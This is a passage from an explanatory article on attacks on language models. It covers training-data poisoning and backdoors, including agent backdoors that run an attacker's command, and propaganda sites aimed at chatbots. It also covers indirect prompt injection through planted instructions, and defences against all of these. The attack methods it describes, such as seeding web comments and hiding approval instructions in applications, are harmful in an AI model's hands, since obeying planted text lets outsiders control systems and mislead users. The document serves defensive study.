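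Further clean training weakened the effect, but at very different speeds. In Pythia, the attack's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more steps, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In Llama, 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought it close to zero. Corrective training worked much faster. After about 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo was below 30%, and similar training brought Pythia's almost to zero.

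That last result is encouraging, but the researchers knew that the backdoor affected the choice of language and could train against that. Ordinary safety training might also work against a backdoor for harmful requests, since it teaches models to refuse them. It is less likely to help against a behaviour nobody has thought of.

None of the 72 models received full safety training, and even the largest was much smaller than the leading commercial models. Souly and colleagues describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive such training as mixed. In one study, gibberish backdoors survived, but backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not. The research team called the gibberish backdoor "unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models" in a statement reproduced in OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors*.

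### A harmful behaviour after full training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for a more dangerous behaviour, using a backdoor meant to make an agent run an attacker's program. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. All training after the first stage, including safety training and practice on real tasks, used clean data.

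The attack never worked with 250 poisoned documents in five runs across the three model sizes. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the largest model ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and about half the time in a single attempt. A different kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts, also with 32 attempts each.

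The number of documents is only a rough basis for comparing the two experiments, because the poisoned documents here averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. But even with 2,500 of the short documents, which together contain slightly more text than the original 250, the attack succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts in four runs. This supports the argument in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

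It is still unclear whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more for complex behaviours. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate was 20.8% for a model trained on 40 billion tokens and 0.8% for a larger model trained on 100 billion. The drop could reflect dilution, but chance could also account for much of it, because each figure comes from a single run. Three runs of the same set-up at the 0.1% poisoning rate had success rates ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%.

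Larger models were more vulnerable when given the same poison and the same amount of text. For the more effective trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Extrapolating this to commercial models would be risky because the largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters.

### False claims without a trigger

Unlike a backdoor, which affects only people whose input contains the trigger, false statements in training text can affect anyone who asks about the subject. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack that put such statements into The Pile, a popular open collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard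 medical tests, so a hospital comparing test scores would not have detected the poisoning.

In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% is 2.6 million tokens, about six times the text in the 250 gibberish documents. The two results concern different kinds of harm, so they don't show that misinformation needs more text than a backdoor does. The physician Babatunde Carew points out that the medical study used only one training dataset.

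A false claim has to compete with more correct text on some subjects than on others. The supplementary information to the medical study shows that The Pile mentions depression, strokes and blood pressure very often, but some individual drugs rarely. By the argument above, a false claim about one of those drugs should be easier to plant, although it would reach fewer patients.

Later training may remove much of a planted bias. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the rates were 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean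 one. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

In the experiment with agents, by contrast, larger models ended up with stronger backdoors. The results may differ because the bias, unlike the backdoors, had no trigger to separate it from the rest of what the model learned, so general training could weaken it. But neither study tested this explanation, and the studies also differed in model sizes, training and measurements.

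### Getting text into a web-scale dataset

To poison a model, an attacker must first get text into its training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, identified two weaknesses in how people build large datasets. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after somebody compiles the list but before a developer downloads the content. Others include periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, and a snapshot may capture a bad edit before volunteers undo it. The researchers concluded that an outsider could poison such datasets at reasonable cost.

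Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which they put at 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset. Those figures imply that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of Dolma. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. Even this smaller share would be far more than 250 documents.

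Graf and colleagues studied text that outsiders add to ordinary web pages, such as comments. They multiplied three probabilities:

$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text survives extraction}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}}\approx 0.0013$$

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore end up in the training data, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation. The 0.13% estimate may be too high, because websites can block automated comments in ways that a saved copy of a page does not show. It is also based on the filters of a single open dataset, and commercial developers may filter differently.

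These were all laboratory experiments, not attacks on the users of a released model. The researchers poisoned data for models they trained themselves, and Graf and colleagues only simulated the comments, to avoid harming real websites. Propaganda sites aimed at chatbots do exist, but their text can also reach a chatbot through web search, without any training. A lack of confirmed backdoors in commercial models would be only weak evidence that none exist, because a working backdoor stays hidden until somebody uses the trigger.

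### Cleaning the data

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by whether they clean the data before training, change the training or examine the finished model. Cleaning starts with provenance, a record of where each document came from and who could have altered it. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. It recommends using reliable sources, tracking provenance, and protecting data with checksums and digital signatures.

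A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If a dataset's list of addresses includes checksums, a developer can reject pages that have changed since the list was compiled. This would also reject harmless updates, and it can't help if a page already contained poison when the list was compiled. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or filtering comments separately from the main text.

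Filtering for poison is more practical than the earlier calculation about false alarms suggests, because discarding a clean document does very little harm. Suppose a dataset has 260 million documents, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned ones but also removes 1% of the clean ones. The developer would lose 2.6 million clean documents, which would hardly affect the model. Only two or three of 250 poisoned documents would remain, and even 100 were too few for the attack to work in the gibberish experiment. An attacker would have to plant about 25,000 documents to get 250 past the filter.

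A filter may catch 99% of known types of poison but much less of a type written to get past it, as happened with many defences for image classifiers. Hu and colleagues warn that poison can look like ordinary prose, which leaves a filter little to detect.

Removing duplicates stops an attacker from increasing a document's effect by copying it, but it doesn't remove poisoned documents that are worded differently. In the study of web comments, removing duplicate documents did not change how many poisoned pages survived. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the gibberish type of poison, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived because a faithful rewrite preserves the original claim.

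### Searching a trained model for triggers

A developer can also look for backdoors in a finished model, but ordinary tests are little help. After the first stage of training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, and the clean model scored 58.3%.

Testing every possible trigger is not realistic. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ three-token sequences, and testing a million per second would take about 32 years. Souly and colleagues describe methods that narrow the search, such as looking for suspicious neurons and reconstructing inputs that activate them, or training a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Another approach is to flag improbable strings in user input, but ordinary text also contains many of these, which causes false alarms.

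Most searches are easier if the developer knows what the hidden behaviour might be. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs and asking a person to confirm risky ones. This can stop a harmful command even if no one knows the trigger.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the model. An attacker who alters images moves second and can study the finished defence. Developers have the advantage against poisoning only if they keep their training data and have some idea of what to look for.

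### Certificates by partition

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence that comes with a proof. The method divides the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding an example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 200 for one answer over the runner-up, and the other 100 votes go elsewhere. The worst thing a poisoned document can do is move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the lead of 500 by two. It would take 250 documents to produce a tie at 450 each, so fewer than 250 cannot change the result. In general, if $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the top two answers, the result is safe against any number $r$ of added or removed examples with

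$$r < \frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version is removed from one part and the new one may be added to another. Unlike the certificates from randomised smoothing, this one covers a limited number of changes to the training data. It holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it covers backdoors too.

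The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, they could do so against only nine. If the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were split into 1,000 parts, each model would learn from only 50.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no defence can do much better. It conjectures that if a model needs at least $n$ clean examples to get an answer right, the number of poisoned examples it can tolerate in a dataset of $N$ is at most proportional to $N/n$. Partition voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if the individual models learn as efficiently as possible. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general.

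Partition voting is impractical for large language models. If a developer split 260 billion tokens among 1,000 models, each would get 260 million, which is enough for a model with 13 million parameters by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. That model would be a thousandth of the size of the original and far less capable. Larger models would still have too little training text, and running 1,000 full-sized models would take 1,000 times as much computation for every answer.

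Voting also works poorly for text, because many words can reasonably come next. If the most popular token gets 120 of 1,000 votes and the runner-up gets 110, the certificate holds only if fewer than five documents are poisoned, and only for that token. The method is more realistic for a classifier, such as a spam filter, that chooses among a few labels and can learn them from little data.

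## Planted text in the pages that chatbots and agents read

Many chatbots search the web while they answer a question. The software adds text from the pages it finds to the user's question, and the model bases its answer on both. This process, called retrieval, lets a model use news published after its training. It also lets someone change a chatbot's answers by publishing a page that the search finds, without getting anything into the training data. The chatbot may repeat false claims from the page or carry out instructions written in it.

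### The Pravda network

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes a likely attempt to do this. The Pravda network republishes claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers on about 150 websites in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT.

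The American Sunlight Project suspects that the network writes for AI models instead of people, and calls this tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The evidence of intent is circumstantial, since a cheap automated operation might simply have failed to find readers. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined the term write only of a "potential intent".

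NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It tested each claim with a neutral question, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt meant to elicit misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.6% of responses, refuted it in 48.2% and gave no real answer in 18.2%. Six of the ten explained why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media app, although he had not banned it and the app had never been available in Ukraine.

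*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025, the researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate copies of each chatbot in each city.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
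| Prompts | 45, on 15 false claims | 13 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a warning to be cautious | Confirming it |
| Responses that repeated a claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Responses that linked to the network | 12.4% | 8% |

### Why the two studies disagree

The chatbots linked to the network's sites at fairly similar rates in both studies. Most of the gap in how often they repeated its claims therefore probably comes from what the prompts asked for and how the researchers scored the answers.

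NewsGuard wrote a third of its prompts to elicit misinformation. If all of them had succeeded, they would account for 150 of the 151 responses that repeated a claim. The real number must be lower, because ordinary questions also produced false answers in NewsGuard's examples, but NewsGuard gives only a combined rate for the three kinds of prompt. Its scoring was also stricter, because it counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning.

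The choice of chatbots probably matters less. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* lists rates for each chatbot from NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini averaged 31%, close to the 35% for all ten chatbots. The Decoder also reports that Copilot stopped quoting the network directly in March 2025. But nearly all the links that Alyukov and colleagues found in April came from Copilot, so the change seems to have been incomplete.

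Neither rate is precise, because both studies covered few claims. The smaller study's 416 responses came from 13 prompts, each repeated 32 times. One more prompt that fooled every chatbot every time would have raised the rate from 5% to about 12%. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) later published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the false claims, but it covered only two of NewsGuard's prompts and doesn't settle the matter.

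### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the false answers to data voids, topics that reliable sources have published little about. All 34 responses that linked to the network came from narrow prompts, either NewsGuard's or new ones about very specific claims in the network's articles. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no links to the network in 96 responses.

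An invented event easily creates a data void. Newspapers normally report that an event didn't happen only after a rumour about it has spread far enough to need a correction. Before then, the only pages about the event may be the fabricated ones.

The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced links in response to all kinds of prompts. This argument is weak because planted pages compete with reliable ones on well-covered topics, so even a successful campaign would have most of its effect on topics that reliable pages barely cover. Similarly, the backdoors in the poisoning experiments needed a trigger that was rare in clean text. The researchers are more convincing when they point out that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, which would be an odd way to target gaps in coverage.

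The two explanations are also compatible. Lawfare describes how a false story can fill a data void once enough fringe sites have repeated it. Whether the publisher had chatbots in mind makes no difference to someone who gets a false answer, but it does matter for the remedy. More reliable reporting on neglected subjects would help in either case, while blocking the network's sites would leave the original Russian sources in place.

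### Retrieval and poisoned training

NewsGuard's report discusses both search results and training data, but planted text affects chatbots differently through each. A page that a chatbot retrieves can change its answers within a day, and the effect can disappear if the page is removed or the search engine ranks it lower. Text in the training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it and releases the model. Deleting the page after that doesn't change the model, because the text has already influenced its parameters.

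Retrieval also leaves more evidence, since a chatbot can show which pages it used. But according to a study from Washington University in St. Louis, the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI-generated search summaries.

Researchers could tell the two routes apart by asking the same question with web search switched off. If the chatbot still repeats the claim, it probably learned the claim in training. Neither study made this comparison, so both are weak evidence that the Pravda network has changed any model's parameters.

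Web search has had mixed effects on accuracy. In NewsGuard's audits, the share of chatbot responses that repeated false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while the share that gave no answer fell from 31% to zero. The Decoder links the drop in non-answers to the introduction of web search. By subtraction, the share of responses that refuted the claims also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions that the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose less, from 26% to 35%. The claims also change between audits, so part of the rise may come from harder questions.

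### Tests in 2026

The newest audit, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), is more favourable to chatbots. The US broadcaster and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran that had appeared since December 2025. In mid-July, they asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each story. On average, the chatbots correctly refuted the story about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, including those that corrected the story only after repeating it for several paragraphs.

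This result can't be compared directly with the 33.6% from 2025, because the stories were different and NPR used no prompts designed to elicit misinformation. All the questions were in English, which may also matter. A study in *Nature* found that language models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, which the researchers attributed to the government's control over Chinese-language media.

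NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. Even by this lenient standard, search engines failed more often than chatbots. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to refute the stories. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

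Because the questions are rare, the false answers reach fewer people, but the answers are also easy to manipulate. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's search summaries were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later, although they sometimes noted that it might be a joke. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Germain gives no success rate, and no other page on the subject contradicted his, so the test doesn't show how easily a chatbot would repeat a false claim about a well-known person.

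Businesses have a financial reason to do the same. Futurism's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* reports that Google's AI used material from paid press releases to answer a question about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey. After the BBC's investigation, Google changed its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI responses, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, a Bulgarian account of the BBC's follow-up, says people were still using the same trick.

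### Instructions hidden in data

If a chatbot only answers questions, planted text can at most mislead the person who reads the answer. Planted instructions can do more damage if the model is part of an agent, which can send emails, run programs or buy things. Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications. An applicant could hide a sentence in the application that instructs the model to approve it. This is called indirect prompt injection, and if it works, the applicant has controlled a system that they had no access to.

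Database software had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites build a database command by inserting a visitor's input into prepared text. In SQL, the usual language for such commands, some characters have a special meaning, so a visitor who typed them could change the command, for example to read other people's records. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's input separately. The database has already fixed what the command does, so it can only treat the input as a value to store or look up.

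Language models have no such separation. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an analysis that the UK National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous for this reason. A language model calculates

$$p(t_{n+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_n)$$

which is the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page are all part of the same sequence $t_1,\dots,t_n$. A developer can put markers around the web page, but the markers are tokens too. The model has only learned from examples to treat the text between them differently. This tendency may be strong for text like that in the examples, but training gives no guarantee for text that an attacker has designed to be different.

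David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

The argument shows that current models offer no guarantee against attacks. It doesn't show how often attacks succeed, and developers may be able to make successful ones very rare. A future model could also process instructions and data separately. But as long as a model has to understand a document to work on it, the document must be able to influence what the model does, so strict separation is harder than in a database.

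### What a success rate means

Testers can measure how often a model obeys planted instructions. A rate of 1% per attempt sounds low, but attackers can often try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
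| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Reducing the success rate from 1% to 0.1% forces an attacker to make ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a serious obstacle if each attempt costs money or risks discovery, but an attacker with a program that can place the text on thousands of pages can make the extra attempts easily.

Real attempts are not independent. If half of the tasks are immune and an attack on the other half succeeds 2% of the time, the average rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen task has only a 43% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure may do much better than the formula predicts. A fixed set of old attacks is a poor measure of what such an attacker can do, which is also why image classifiers need testing with adaptive attacks. A useful report would therefore give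 the success rate after many attempts by someone who knows the defence, as well as the rate for a single attempt.

As with the school bus tests, it takes about 300 attempts without a success to rule out a rate of 1%.

The number of targets also matters. If 10,000 agents read the same planted page and 1% follow its instructions, the attacker controls about 100 of them without trying any agent twice.

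Monitoring can shorten the attacker's series of attempts. David C recommends logging what the model reads and does, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failed attempts may be visible. If the defender notices each failed attempt with probability $d$ and then blocks the attacker for good, the chance that the attacker succeeds first is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success ($p=1\%$) and the defender notices 5% of failures ($d=5\%$), the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is at most 17%, however many attempts they make. If the defender notices 20% of failures, it is at most 5%. The calculation understates the risk if the attacker can start again under another name or practise on a private copy of the system.

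### Training and filtering

One defence is to train models to prioritise the developer's and user's instructions over anything in a document that looks like an instruction. Developers can also mark which parts of the input are data. David C cites Microsoft work showing that this makes injection harder.

Users often want a model to follow instructions in a document, such as when they ask an agent to install a program according to its manual or do what a colleague's email requests. A model that ignores all embedded instructions would be useless for these tasks. But if it follows instructions that seem relevant to the task, an attacker can try to make a planted instruction seem relevant.

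Another defence is a classifier that looks for planted instructions before the model reads the text. David C points out that blocking known phrases works poorly because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A trained classifier can recognise some rewordings, but it will also flag harmless pages. Suppose it catches 95% of planted instructions and wrongly removes 1% of ordinary pages. An agent that reads 50 ordinary pages for a task would lose at least one about 39% of the time. This may not matter for a general summary, but it could if the missing page contained the one fact the user needed.

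If the model follows 1% of planted instructions and the classifier independently misses 5%, 0.05% get past both. An attacker would have a 5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 39% chance in 1,000. The true chance may be higher, because an attacker can write text that gets past both at once.

### Limiting what the text can cause

The remaining approach assumes that some planted instructions will succeed and limits the harm they can do. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model's judgement. He quotes a rule from an online discussion between two software developers: a model working on text from some person should have no more privileges than that person has. Under this rule, an assistant that reads email from strangers would have no access to private files or to tools that send messages, so nothing in a stranger's email could make it leak those files.

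Such an assistant is also much less useful. It could summarise a customer's complaint, but it couldn't look up the order and send a refund. A developer can restore some of the usefulness by letting the assistant propose the refund and asking a person to approve it, but this takes up that person's time. Someone who has to approve dozens of routine actions a day may stop reading them carefully.

More elaborate designs try to keep more usefulness. David C names research by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. In one design of this kind, a model plans the steps from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the plan needs. Ordinary software then passes this information on as a value, much as a parameterised query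 does. A planted instruction can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it.

This works well if the user's request determines the steps in advance, as in "find the date of the meeting in this email and put it in my calendar". It works poorly if the next step depends on what the agent reads, as when it has to diagnose a software fault from an error report. Restricting an agent's actions also doesn't stop it from using false information, such as the Pravda network's claims. If a planted page gives the wrong bank account number for a supplier, the agent may follow the correct plan and pay the wrong person.

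David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if none of this reduces the risk enough. He also warns that the history of SQL injection could repeat itself. Websites started using databases long before most of them adopted the remedy, and a decade of break-ins followed.

### How common real attacks are

There is no reliable count of attacks through planted text. An analysis in the Japanese technology publication @IT gives a rough idea of how often attacks of any kind on AI systems reach the news. It uses the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which gained about 9,900 entries between August 2024 and August 2026. About 240 of them, or roughly 2%, involved an attack on an AI system. Only some of these involved confirmed misuse and harm, and most of the confirmed cases came in the second year.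 The analysis links this to the growing use of agents.

The OECD has no category for attacks on AI, so the 240 comes from one author's own classification. The database contains only cases reported by the press or other public sources, and they are sorted partly automatically. It also includes discrimination, malfunctions and events that could have caused harm but did not, so the 2% would change if the press reported more of any of these. The 2% is also not a risk per user or per task, because nobody knows how many times people used AI systems in those two years.

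The true number of attacks is probably higher. A manipulated system usually keeps running without an error message, as the @IT analysis notes, so nobody records the attack unless someone notices that the output is wrong. In the publicly known cases, attackers mostly targeted the system's inputs and permissions rather than the model itself. The analysis therefore advises companies to start by checking what each agent can connect to and do.
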